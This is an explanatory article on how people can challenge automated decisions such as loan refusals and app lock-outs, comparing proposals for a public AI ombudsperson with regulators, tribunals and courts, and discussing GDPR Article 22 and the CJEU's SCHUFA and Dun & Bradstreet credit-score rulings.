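# A public AI ombudsperson and the right to human review of automated decisions: designs and evidence

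## Automated decisions and the ways to challenge them

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people, or to advise the humans who make them. Lenders use it to approve or refuse credit, employers to screen applicants and dismiss workers, and governments to award or stop benefits. Decisions like these, which have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, are called consequential decisions. The organisation that uses the system is called its deployer, whether it built or bought the software.

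Recourse is anything a person can do to get an automated decision explained, corrected or reversed, or to get compensation for it. One form is human review, in which someone with the authority to change the decision reconsiders it at the affected person's request. Another is a complaint to an ombudsperson, an independent office that investigates individual complaints free of charge, outside the courts.

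### How a loan refusal comes about

A lender can't observe in advance whether a loan applicant will repay, so it estimates this from things it can observe. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter in a manual for bank examiners from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor, describes the usual method and still contains text from March 2007. Analysts compare past accounts that went well with accounts that went badly, identify the characteristics that separate them (earlier repayments, current debts, time in the job, time at the address) and assign points to each answer. The points add up to a score.

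Suppose, with invented numbers, that our applicant gets 40 points for time in the job, 15 for renting, 55 for income and 40 for repayment history, for a total of 150. The lender approves only applicants who score at or above its cut-off of 160, so it refuses. The repayment score is low because the credit file shows a debt collection account. Without that account, the applicant would have earned 70 points for repayment history and 180 in total.

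The lender's choice of cut-off score is a business decision. According to the FDIC chapter, a lender weighs the revenue from approving more people against the losses from more bad accounts, and another lender with an identical scorecard might have approved an applicant whom the first one rejected.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) expresses the same process as a formula. The lender grants the loan if p̂(x̃) > τ, where x̃ is the information it holds about the applicant, p̂(x̃) is its model's estimate of the probability of repayment, and τ is the threshold. A refusal can go wrong because the information is false or because the model misjudges people with these characteristics. It can also go wrong when the information and the estimate are both right, because the applicant would have repaid anyway. If the threshold is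 90% and the applicant's true probability of repayment is 88%, about 88 of every hundred such applicants the lender refuses would have repaid. None of those refusals is a mistake under the lender's own policy, so the number of "wrong" decisions depends on the standard used to judge them.

### Where a human may stand

Human oversight means that a person is involved before a decision takes effect, whether or not anyone complains, while human review happens afterwards and only on request. Our lender could have both or neither.

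Lenders often provide human oversight by setting a band of scores around the cut-off, within which staff judge each application themselves. Staff may also override the score in either direction. The FDIC chapter tells examiners to expect considerable caution with overrides, since a high volume of them amounts to having no cut-off. The San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second Review Process* warns that giving some applicants a subjective second look without consistent guidelines may lead to unlawful disparities between groups. Lenders therefore have sound reasons to keep discretion narrow, but these conflict with the interests of an applicant who wants somebody to look at the case afresh.

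Article 22 of the GDPR, the European data protection law, gives people a right to human intervention when a decision is solely automated, meaning that no human had a real part in it. Draft guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, tests for "meaningful human involvement" (*Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*, a legal commentary, interprets this as involvement by a person who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change the outcome. Many workplaces seem to fall short of that. After engaging with more than 30 employers, the ICO found that they often relied solely on recruitment tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*.

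A human in the process can make a decision harder to contest. As *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out, the person affected must then also understand how the human used the model's recommendation. An applicant whose file a loan officer really did consider may therefore have a murkier decision to challenge and, under a law confined to solely automated decisions, no right to challenge it. Mixed decisions are common, at least where the newest tools are concerned. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 80% of the financial firms that answered had deployed AI agents, mostly to recommend actions to humans, and that only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. (The question concerned agents, so it leaves out the older scorecards that refuse people with no agent involved.)

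### The steps of recourse

The steps below run from the cheapest to the most demanding. People do skip some and repeat others.

Notice is the first step in challenging an automated decision. It does not change the outcome by itself, but an applicant who does not know that a system took part has no reason to ask about it. Useful notice also explains how to challenge the decision, and *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls for clear eligibility, easy filing and plain language. UK lenders already have duties of this kind, and *Look before you leap*, from their trade body, the CCTA, reminds members to tell customers about automated decisions and give them clear routes to human intervention. Practice elsewhere has been patchy. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) cites findings by the AI Now Institute, a research group, that some US states had failed to notify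 people of a decision or tell them how to appeal. It also cites a survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against content moderation. Many struggled, often because the platform gave no instructions for starting an appeal.

An explanation might give the applicant a counterfactual, such as that the lender would have approved the loan if their income had been slightly higher. Computer scientists call acting on such advice "algorithmic recourse", a narrower sense of "recourse" that assumes the refusal was right. Someone who thinks the refusal was wrong needs evidence of an error, and explanations provide surprisingly little. For example, an explanation might show that asking for a larger loan would have improved the applicant's chances. That looks absurd, and may well mean that the model makes an error somewhere. But Freiesleben and colleagues prove, for three common explanation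 methods, that such a result establishes at most that the model is wrong about some case similar to the applicant's, so its decision on the applicant can still be correct.

Explaining an algorithm in more detail can make people less likely to challenge its mistakes. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, reports an experiment in which 8,860 UK adults saw five invented credit decisions, three of them wrong, and chose whether to accept or challenge each. Everyone saw the applicant's true profile. One group also saw a plain description of all the data available to the algorithm. In that group, 92% challenged the refusal based on false data, 77% challenged one that relied on a single factor and ignored a £180,000 income, and 51% challenged one that left out relevant facts. Other groups learned which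 factors mattered and how. Among those who also saw the exact decision rule, only about 59% challenged the single-factor decision and 31% the one that left out relevant facts, drops of 18 and 20 percentage points, though these participants felt more confident about challenging a decision than the first group did. One of the researchers' hypotheses is that people given a rule check whether the algorithm followed it and forget to ask whether the rule makes sense.

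The 92% figure is probably higher than it would be in practice, because participants were shown the true profile, warned that the algorithm could err and paid for right answers. A real applicant can spot a false entry only if the lender discloses it.

Correcting the data is the step that would help our applicant. If the debt collection account belongs to someone else with the same name, removing it brings the score to 180, and the lender cannot easily defend the refusal without rejecting its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues propose giving applicants limited "what-if" access to the model so that they can see whether a correction changes the result. It may not. If the corrected score were 155, the refusal would stand, even though the file was now accurate. Correcting a record also does not oblige the lender to decide again, unless another rule does, and it does not fix a badly designed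 scorecard.

Human review inside the organisation can go further, because a person can consider facts that the scorecard leaves out. The applicant might show that a bank's error caused the missed payments, or that a new job starts next month. Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence. They also describe another ground for reversal, which few applicants could find unaided. Many models fit the same past data about equally well and differ only in arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used in training. If 30 of 100 such models would approve the applicant and 70 would refuse, at least 30 are wrong whichever decision is right. A model drawn at random from this set therefore has at least a 30% chance of misjudging the applicant. This estimate assumes that the data are correct and that the lender has no good reason to prefer its own model to the others.

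The weakness of internal review is that the organisation judges itself. The legal scholar Margot Kaminski, quoted by Lyons and colleagues, doubts that a company will provide "adequate process and fair results" when its interests differ from its users'. Still, most disputes over algorithmic decisions probably end at this stage through negotiation between the person and the organisation, so the quality of internal review matters more than its place in the sequence suggests.

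A complaint to an outside body brings in someone with no stake in the refusal, who can demand the file and test the lender's account. It takes longer, and what it can achieve depends on the type of body. A court can give a binding judgment, compensation and an authoritative reading of the law. Lyons and colleagues note that cost, time and ignorance of their rights keep many people from going to court.

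### Ombudsperson, regulator, tribunal and court

These four bodies are easy to confuse, and some offices combine two roles. The table shows the usual pattern, based mainly on British arrangements.

| Body | Who may complain | Cost to the person | Does the result bind? | Faults that affect many people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ombudsperson | A customer or citizen, normally after complaining to the organisation | None | In many consumer schemes, on the company once the consumer accepts; public-sector offices usually recommend | Some offices can open an own-initiative investigation, without waiting for a complaint |
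| Regulator | Anyone may report a breach; the regulator chooses what to pursue | None | Orders and fines bind the organisation, but the complainant may get nothing | Its main strength: it can order a change of practice |
| Tribunal | A person with a right of appeal or claim in the tribunal's subject | Free or low | Yes | Mostly one case at a time |
| Court | A person with a legal claim | Often high | Yes | It can rule a whole policy unlawful, or hear a group claim |

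An ombudsperson is the body that comes closest to what our applicant needs. According to Resolver's *Ombudsmen*, a complainant in the UK consumer schemes goes to the company first and can turn to the ombudsman after eight weeks, or sooner if the company admits deadlock. The company pays the charge.

A regulator enforces rules against organisations and need not settle each person's dispute, which can disappoint people who expect it to act as an ombudsperson. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) describes critics who threatened legal action over thousands of data protection complaints that, in their view, the regulator had ignored. One investigation into a faulty scorecard might help more people than a thousand individual replies, but it would not resolve the case of the applicant refused a loan because of a false debt record.

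A court conducting judicial review of a government decision can rule only on whether the decision was lawful, but a tribunal hearing an appeal on the merits can make the decision again, as LawTeacher's *Tribunals, Inquiries and Ombudsman Lecture* explains. This matters greatly to someone who has lost a benefit, because a court that finds the agency's method unlawful may send the case back, and the agency may then lawfully refuse again. Tribunals are also informal enough that claimants often represent themselves, according to Digestible Notes' *Tribunals and Ombudsmen*. However, our loan applicant's dispute is with a private lender, and there is generally no tribunal for such disputes.

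### Measuring whether recourse works

Six measures make it possible to compare schemes as different as credit disputes and benefit appeals. Awareness is the share of affected people who know that an automated system was involved and that they can challenge the result. Uptake is the share of adverse decisions that people challenge. The reversal rate is the share of challenged decisions that the reviewing body changes in the person's favour. Time taken is the time from the challenge to the final answer. For someone without wages or benefits, a favourable answer after a year may come too late to prevent the harm. Compliance is how far deployers do what the law or a ruling requires. System correction is whether a successful challenge leads the deployer to fix the underlying fault for everyone else.

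The share of all adverse decisions that the scheme corrects is uptake multiplied by the reversal rate, but published figures often include only the reversal rate. If people challenge 50 of 1,000 refusals and 40 are reversed, uptake is 5%, the reversal rate is 80%, and the scheme has changed 4% of refusals.

We cannot infer from the 40 reversals how many of the other 950 refusals were wrong, because the people who challenge are not a random sample of those refused. For example, imagine two lenders that each refuse 1,000 people and whose reviewers always reach the right answer. The first wrongly refuses 50 people and the second wrongly refuses 800. At each lender, 40 of the people wrongly refused challenge the decision, along with 10 who were rightly refused. Both lenders therefore report 50 challenges and 40 reversals, even though 5% of the first lender's refusals were wrong and 80% of the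 second's were.

The general relation is short. Write *w* for the share of refusals that are wrong, *a* for the chance that a wrongly refused person challenges, *b* for the chance that a rightly refused person does, and *r* for the reversal rate. Then, with accurate reviewers,

r / (1 − r) = [w / (1 − w)] × (a / b).

The reversal rate equals the error rate only when *a* equals *b*. If people with strong cases are more likely to challenge, as one might expect, the reversal rate overstates the error rate among everyone refused. It can also understate it, if the people the system most often misjudges have the least time, money or knowledge of their rights.

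Reviewers also make errors. They may reverse a sound decision because new evidence has arrived or because settling is cheaper than arguing, and a reviewer who defers to the software will reverse few decisions however bad the software is. The direct remedy is to review a random sample of unchallenged decisions as carefully as the challenged ones.

Even then, a second look at a refused loan application can find false data or a misapplied rule, but it cannot establish whether the applicant would have repaid. Lenders have the same problem when they build their models, because they never see how refused applicants would have performed. They make assumptions about those applicants instead, a procedure called reject inferencing. They could lend to people they would otherwise refuse and observe the results, but the FDIC chapter describes this as too costly and potentially harmful to do just to improve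 a model.

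## Proposals for a public AI ombudsperson

In the UK, a bank customer who is refused a loan can take the dispute to an ombudsman, but a job applicant rejected by a screening tool or a courier locked out of a delivery app cannot. The rules and principles for AI written by governments and companies do little for such people. The think tank Chatham House observes that the accountability they promise often consists of audits and impact assessments, with no provision for a remedy.

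Researchers and legislators have proposed public offices to fill the gap. The more recent proposals, however, are for regulators and not for ombudspersons.

### What each proposal would create

A 2022 white paper from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed an ombudsperson for AI. According to Route Fifty's *Make AI accountable by adding redress tools, researchers say*, the office would investigate and resolve complaints as an independent arbiter, and keep a public repository of AI incidents so that developers and deployers could learn from each other's mistakes. The paper also proposed letting people harmed by AI complain to the agency overseeing the system or sue.

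In 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, recommended only that the UK government explore the idea of an AI ombudsman.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of the UK Parliament, went much further in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September after ten hearings and more than 70 written submissions. It found the law "patchy and confused" and the many regulators uncoordinated, which left people unable to get redress. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, counts 20 recommendations and 39 conclusions in the report but no draft clauses.

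The committee's announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), describes a single statutory body that would be the central point of contact for concerns about AI. It would also monitor harms, set codes of practice and punish wrongdoing. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the body could also test systems, approve high-risk ones before use, and order dangerous ones off the market. It could order remedies in individual cases, without prohibitive costs for the person affected.

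The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, rightly calls this a "single AI regulator". The power to order individual remedies would make it similar to an ombudsperson, but would not require it to decide every complaint. A body that also had to approve new systems and police the companies that make them might well give the courier's case the lowest priority.

New York City's Introduction 919, a bill that Julie Won sponsored in May 2026, is more modest. The summary in NYC Council's *Establishing an office of artificial intelligence oversight* (2026) places the new office inside the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, under a director appointed by the department's commissioner. The office would run an online portal and respond to complaints about uses of AI that violate the consumer protection laws the commissioner enforces. It could then recommend enforcement or refer the complaint to another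 agency. It would not help someone who received a wrong decision from a lawful system, and a rejected job applicant may not count as a consumer.

| Proposal | What a complainant could get | Type of body |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley white paper, 2022 | An investigation and a resolution by an independent arbiter | Ombudsperson |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023 | Depends on the design | Ombudsperson, as an idea to explore |
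| Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026 | Possibly an order for a remedy | Regulator with powers over individual cases |
| New York City Introduction 919, 2026 | A response, a referral or a recommendation to enforce the law | Complaints desk inside a regulator |

The UK government's response to the Joint Committee was due on 14 November 2026. It had not appeared when ten campaigners and academics asked the prime minister for an independent oversight body, in a letter Open Rights Group posted on 1 December. Privacy International, one of the signatories' organisations, notes in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed without any commitments. In earlier evidence on the UK Parliament website, the AI minister pointed to existing regulators and said the AI Security Institute adds a deeper understanding of models before their release. The institute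 does not handle complaints from the public.

Canada came closer to legislating. A bill that lapsed in January 2025 would have created an AI commissioner with broad powers, though again more to enforce rules than to settle disputes. Much of the argument concerned independence. In one committee exchange on openparliament.ca, the questioner asked whether the commissioner should report to the minister or directly to Parliament. An expert witness, also on openparliament.ca, saw enormous benefits in an independent officer and suggested, as a second-best option, moving some of the commissioner's powers to a tribunal with more experts.

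### One complaint from start to finish

Mary-Ann Stephenson chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), Britain's equality regulator. At a hearing in February 2026, which the Joint Committee published as *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), she described an Uber Eats driver who could not log in to work because facial recognition software did not recognise him. The software was worse at recognising Black faces. The driver struggled to find any way to get redress except a court case, which he could not have afforded without the EHRC's support.

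Suppose a courier in the same position could go to an AI ombudsperson instead. The app failed to match the courier's selfie with the photo on file, and the company closed the account. The steps below combine features of the proposals with ombudspersons' usual practice.

**Eligibility.** An office limited to the public sector would have to turn the courier away, because the dispute is with a company. If the office took only complaints about "AI", the courier would need its help to find out whether the complaint qualified, since the courier does not know whether a neural network, a simple rule or a hurried employee closed the account. It would be better to define the remit by the decision, so that anyone who has lost work, credit or a benefit through a process involving software can complain. The remit should also include self-employed people, or the company could defeat the complaint by arguing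 that the courier was never an employee.

The courier may be one of hundreds affected. If a union or charity can complain for all of them, the office does the technical work once and reaches people who would never have complained. According to Route Fifty, the Berkeley paper credits civil society organisations with uncovering most of the harmful or biased AI applications found in recent years, so they would be natural complainants. But a group case can be settled on terms that suit most members without anyone examining individual facts, such as a courier's broken camera.

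Requiring people to complain to the company first keeps easy cases from reaching the ombudsperson. The eight weeks that the UK consumer schemes allow are tolerable for a disputed bank charge but could be ruinous for someone locked out of an account they need for work. The law could set a shorter limit for cases involving lost income, or let the ombudsperson reopen the account while the case continues. Reopening accounts could weaken face checks, which companies use partly to stop people from renting their accounts to others.

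A courier's complaint might involve data protection, discrimination and employment status, which in the UK means dealing with the Information Commissioner's Office, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and an employment tribunal. If the ombudsperson's office only tells the courier whom to write to next, it adds a step without resolving the complaint. The office could instead transfer the file, with the courier's consent, and keep one caseworker responsible for it. Tribunal claims have time limits, which would keep running during the referral unless Parliament legislated to pause them.

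The caseworker needs the selfies, the match scores, the pass mark and whatever a human reviewer saw before closing the account. The delivery company may not have these records, because the firm that supplies the software may send it only a "pass" or "fail". The power to demand records therefore has to extend to suppliers. The Joint Committee makes the related criticism that current law lets powerful developers pass liability to deployers who are less able to identify the risks.

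Records show how the system treated one courier. To learn whether it works worse for some faces, the office has to test it on many. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software wrongly rejects 1% of selfies from light-skinned couriers and 5% from dark-skinned ones. If each courier takes 20 checks a month, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful rejection in the month is

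1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18% for light-skinned couriers, and 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% for dark-skinned couriers.

A single failed check could happen at either rate, so our courier's case cannot reveal the difference by itself. Large differences do occur in practice. Stephenson told the committee about a Home Office report on the algorithm used with the police national database, which gave false matches of up to 9.9% for Black women. (A false match puts an innocent person under suspicion. The courier's problem is the opposite error, a failure to match.)

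**Finding.** The office then has to decide what standard to judge the lock-out by. The company may have exactly followed a lawful policy, even though the courier is who they say they are. In that case, an office that could only review legality would have to reject the complaint, while one that could consider whether the result was fair to the courier would probably uphold it.

A company can ignore advice, so an advisory finding would do little for the courier unless the company feared bad publicity. Governments usually prefer recommendations for public bodies, reasoning that ministers should answer to Parliament for what they spend. If findings are binding, companies will want a hearing, written reasons and an appeal. The more of these the law provides, the more the office will resemble a tribunal, with a tribunal's delays.

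As a remedy, the courier might get the account back, compensation for lost earnings, and another way to prove their identity when the camera fails. Repairing the recognition software would be a separate remedy, which the company has more reason to resist. If the office can award only individual compensation, the company may find it cheaper to keep paying the few who complain than to repair the software.

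**Publication.** The office would publish the case without the courier's name. Naming the company would warn other couriers, but it might also lead companies to fight cases they would otherwise settle. The Joint Committee, like the Berkeley researchers, wanted a public repository of incidents, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. The entries would be far more useful if they included the number of people each system had made decisions about, because a count of upheld complaints alone cannot show how common a fault is.

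Some months later, someone should check whether wrongful rejections have fallen. If they have not, an office with the power to investigate on its own initiative can do so, and can pass its evidence to a regulator that can impose a fine.

An ombudsperson would also need funding. When the company pays a charge for each case, as in the UK consumer schemes, it has a reason to settle good complaints early, and sometimes weak ones. A general levy would need a list of payers. A financial scheme can bill licensed banks, but nobody keeps a register of every organisation that uses software to make decisions about people. Taxation avoids this problem, but the office's funding may not keep up with its work. Stephenson told the committee that the EHRC's budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, with only a small increase expected for the coming year, while its responsibilities had grown.

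### Europe's alternative

The EU did not create an AI ombudsperson. Its AI Act directs complaints to market surveillance authorities, which check that products meet legal requirements, and gives new powers to bodies that already protect people's rights.

Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act may complain to one of these authorities. The authority must take the complaint into account in its surveillance work and handle it under its own procedures, but the article does not require it to decide the complainant's case or award anything. If our courier worked in Dublin and complained, the authority might inspect the recognition software, but the account could stay closed. If the company had complied with every duty in the Act, the courier would have no infringement to complain about, even if the lock-out was a mistake. Other remedies, such as a court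 claim, remain open.

Article 77 gives public bodies that supervise or enforce fundamental rights powers to obtain evidence. Ireland's draft legislation lists nine such bodies, including the Ombudsman for Children's Office (OCO), which investigates complaints about how public bodies, schools and voluntary hospitals treat children. OCO's *General Scheme of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026), its April submission to an Irish parliamentary committee, explains how the powers would work. The office could request any documentation created or maintained under the Act, even without a complaint. It could ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of a high-risk system only if it had first sought the documents and they were inadequate. The authority would then have to run the test within a reasonable time and involve the office closely.

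These powers are valuable to an ombudsperson that can already take complaints, and the OCO called the access to documents a meaningful improvement. Using them takes skills that a children's ombudsperson may not have. The files will include risk assessments and descriptions of system architecture and training data, and staff who cannot interpret them will not notice what is missing. The OCO said it would need technical training, lawyers to draft the requests, people to deal with authorities in several sectors, and procedures for deciding when to ask for a test.

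The draft legislation provided no additional resources for any of this. It also gave the nine bodies no place in the forum where the authorities cooperate and no access to the technical experts of the new AI Office of Ireland. The OCO asked for all three, and for a clear duty on authorities to tell it about serious incidents within a time limit.

Even with the money, the Irish arrangement would leave our courier without an ombudsperson. The Article 77 powers help a body do its existing job but do not extend that job to private companies. The OCO pointed out that its remit covers only some of the harm AI may do to children. It asked for child-friendly complaint procedures in the legislation, because the draft had only a general procedure for complaints to the market surveillance authorities.

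### One new office or the existing ones

The best argument for a single new office is that people do not know where to complain. According to Mondaq, witnesses told the Joint Committee that regulators' overlapping roles confuse people whose rights may have been infringed. The laws also have gaps, because the Human Rights Act applies only to public authorities and the Equality Act may not cover a developer that sells its software to other businesses.

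A single office might also notice patterns sooner. Stephenson gave an example from social security, which the EHRC considers less well regulated than healthcare. The UK tax authority, HMRC, tried to use AI to catch people who claimed child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of those cases, Stephenson said, the person had not permanently left. Some might have returned across the Irish land border, and others might never have taken their flight. Each parent would see what looked like a single clerical error, but an office that received a dozen of these complaints could see that the travel data were at fault.

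Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, compared AI with medicines. Both are big business and can do great good or great damage, and no developed country would go without a medicines regulator. The comparison is a reasonable argument for approving risky systems before companies sell them, but a poor one for an ombudsperson, because a medicines regulator does not settle individual patients' claims.

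Computer Weekly reported that the regulators at the February hearing favoured a coordinating body over a single super-regulator, but the transcript is less definite. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom, the communications regulator, called the question a live debate and said that Ofcom would like any coordinating body to delegate matters within Ofcom's expertise. Stephenson wanted the government to start by funding the existing regulators properly, including for joint work. William Malcolm of the ICO said that the ICO had the powers it needed to intervene when things went wrong, although it could not veto a product before launch.

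Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) warn in *AI & Human Rights*, a commentary from the law firm Brabners, that a single body without specialist knowledge of fields as different as healthcare and legal services could make one-size-fits-all rules. They conclude that it would have to work closely with existing regulators. The Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the government on ethical standards, recalls in its *AI follow up report* that most of the evidence it had received earlier was against a separate AI regulator. The committee still thought that existing regulators would need guidance from an independent body.

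These objections are stronger against a body that writes rules and approves products for the whole economy than against one that takes complaints. A caseworker can get a doctor's advice on one refusal of treatment without writing any rules for hospitals. Expertise in software also transfers between sectors better than expertise in medicine, since the recognition software that locked out our courier might work in much the same way in a bank or an exam hall.

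A central body could therefore handle complaints even if sector regulators kept making the rules. Policy Connect's *An Ethical AI Future* proposes a similar arrangement for regulation, in which a statutory central body convenes the sector regulators and fills the gaps between them. For complaints, this would leave loan disputes with the Financial Ombudsman Service, which already handles them, and give the new office the cases that no existing scheme covers. The office could also lend its technical staff to the existing schemes, which would meet much of the OCO's request. This seems more practical than giving one office every dispute about software. It would work only if the new office could decide its cases itself, because otherwise the courier could complain to it but would be no more likely to get a remedy.

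### New York's hiring law and the two complaints

New York City has already tried relying on complaints to enforce Local Law 144, which covers software that employers use to screen candidates for jobs and promotion. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use it. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law in July 2023 and would also house the office proposed in Introduction 919.

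The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined this enforcement in a December 2025 report. The department had received two complaints in about two years. Most of the test calls that the auditors made to 311, the city's helpline, about hiring tools never reached the department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, but the auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

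The law's design probably explains why there were only two complaints in a city of more than eight million people. The auditors' findings make it hard to believe that employers were obeying the law. Candidates learn about a hiring tool mainly from the notice that the employer has to give them. If an employer breaks the law by giving no notice, candidates are unlikely to know they have a reason to complain, so the worst offenders may attract the fewest complaints.

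Introduction 919 would probably help with the misdirected calls, since it provides for an online portal and public outreach, but it would do much less for candidates who never learn that software rejected them. Finding those cases requires inspections that do not depend on complaints, and the gap between one case and 17 suggests that inspectors also need to know what to look for.

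## The European right to human intervention in credit decisions

A New York job applicant can complain that an employer broke Local Law 144, but the law does not make the employer reconsider the application. The GDPR, which has applied across the EU since 2018, goes further by restricting solely automated decisions and, where it permits them, normally letting the affected person ask for human intervention. The two leading judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) on these rules both concern credit scores.

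### What Article 22 forbids and allows

Article 22 of the GDPR applies when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU read the article's "right not to be subject to" such decisions as a prohibition in principle, although the wording sounds as if the applicant has to object first. A lender that makes such a decision without permission therefore breaks the law even if no applicant complains.

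The decision is allowed under three exceptions: it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the organisation, EU or national law authorises it and also protects the person's rights, or the person has given explicit consent. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

A lender that relies on a contract or on consent must at least provide human intervention, let applicants state their view and let them contest the decision. The CJEU held that a national law authorising automated decisions must provide the same safeguards. The loan applicant with someone else's debt on file could therefore ask for a person to take up the case, explain the mix-up to that person and ask for the refusal to be reversed.

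The article gives little detail on how these rights should work. Freiesleben and colleagues quote the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, who call the right to contest "barely articulated". The person who intervenes works for the lender, and the article doesn't specify what they must examine or how independent they must be of whoever set the cut-off. Under the GDPR's general rules, the lender has a month to answer a request and can take two more months in complex cases.

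### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that supplies lenders with scores predicting whether people will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the Court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but cited trade secrecy in refusing to disclose which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

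In October 2018 OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on the result.

The CJEU ruled in December 2023 that automatically calculating the probability that someone will pay can itself be an automated decision, interpreting "decision" broadly. The score had a significant effect because, according to the German court, banks refused the loan in almost all cases when it was too low.

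The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic to OQ. The bank would have to explain that logic but generally could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score.

SCHUFA therefore needs one of the three exceptions whenever lenders rely strongly on its scores. The German court found only one possible basis for an exception, a provision of German data protection law. It seriously doubted that the provision qualified, because it regulates the use of scores and not their calculation. The CJEU left that question to the German court, and five years after her complaint, OQ still had no final result.

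The judgment does not ban credit scoring, and an outside score may fall outside Article 22 if the lender treats it as one consideration among several. It remains unclear how much weight a lender can give the score before Article 22 applies. OQ's dispute was an easy example because lenders followed the score in "almost all cases", so it offers little guidance on a bank that departs from the score a fifth of the time.

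The CJEU also held that courts must fully review a data protection authority's decision on a complaint, rejecting SCHUFA's argument that judges should check only whether the commissioner had handled the complaint properly. A complainant who thinks the authority got the case wrong can therefore ask a court to consider the substance.

### A clerk who only confirms

The barristers' chambers Cloisters notes in *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* that the word "solely" has long worried lawyers. In a hypothetical example, a bank calculates its own scores and asks one clerk to confirm 300 refusals a day, which leaves 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. If this counts as human involvement, employing that clerk takes the refusals outside Article 22, because they are no longer solely automated. The applicants then lose the article's prohibition and safeguards, as well as the GDPR's special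 right to an explanation of the logic.

Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, token gestures of this kind do not count as human involvement, and the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision. Applying that test requires knowing what the clerk sees and does, and the applicant rarely has that information. A court may have to establish the facts, as the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did in 2023 when it found that human involvement in Uber's dismissal of drivers was little more than symbolic.

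Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the SCHUFA judgment as covering banks whose staff take part in credit decisions but follow the score almost every time. That result is right when the score comes from an outside agency, because the agency's calculation is already a decision, and a bank clerk's later involvement does not make it any less automated. But the Court did not examine what bank staff did. It took the "solely automated" condition as satisfied because the German court's question was about an automated calculation. Where the bank does its own scoring, there is no separate agency to hold responsible, and whether the decision is solely automated may still depend on what the clerk does.

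### Dun & Bradstreet and the duty to explain

In the second case, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator refused a woman called CK a €10-a-month phone contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company, had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that this was a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which did not help her understand the score.

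CK now had a final court decision but no explanation. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, refused to act because it thought the company had done enough, although the company had sent nothing new. The information CK did have suggested that her credit standing was very good, yet the operator had turned her away for poor credit.

She sued again, and the Vienna administrative court appointed an expert to say what information she needed. The expert's list included her data, the formula, the value the company had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data would earn the same value. The expert also wanted the company to disclose scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check whether the company's account was true.

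The CJEU set a different standard in February 2025. It reasoned that people cannot usefully state their view or contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it. The company must therefore explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a concise and intelligible way, so that CK can tell which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this duty. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

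In the earlier loan example, a good explanation of this kind would be short. The lender could write that the applicant scored 150, needed 160, and would have scored 180 without the debt collection account. An applicant who has never had such a debt would immediately know what to dispute. The same explanation would help an applicant much less if the file was accurate but the scorecard handled their circumstances badly.

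The Court held that a company does not have to disclose everything to the applicant, but cannot withhold information merely by calling it a trade secret. The company must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the applicant may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the comparison scores the expert wanted. The Court also held that EU law does not permit Austria's rule, which generally excluded access wherever it would compromise a trade secret.

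This lets someone other than the company compare the explanation with the real system, but only if the authority or court has people who can do the comparison. It is also slow. More than five years after winning, CK was still in court over what the company had to do as a result.

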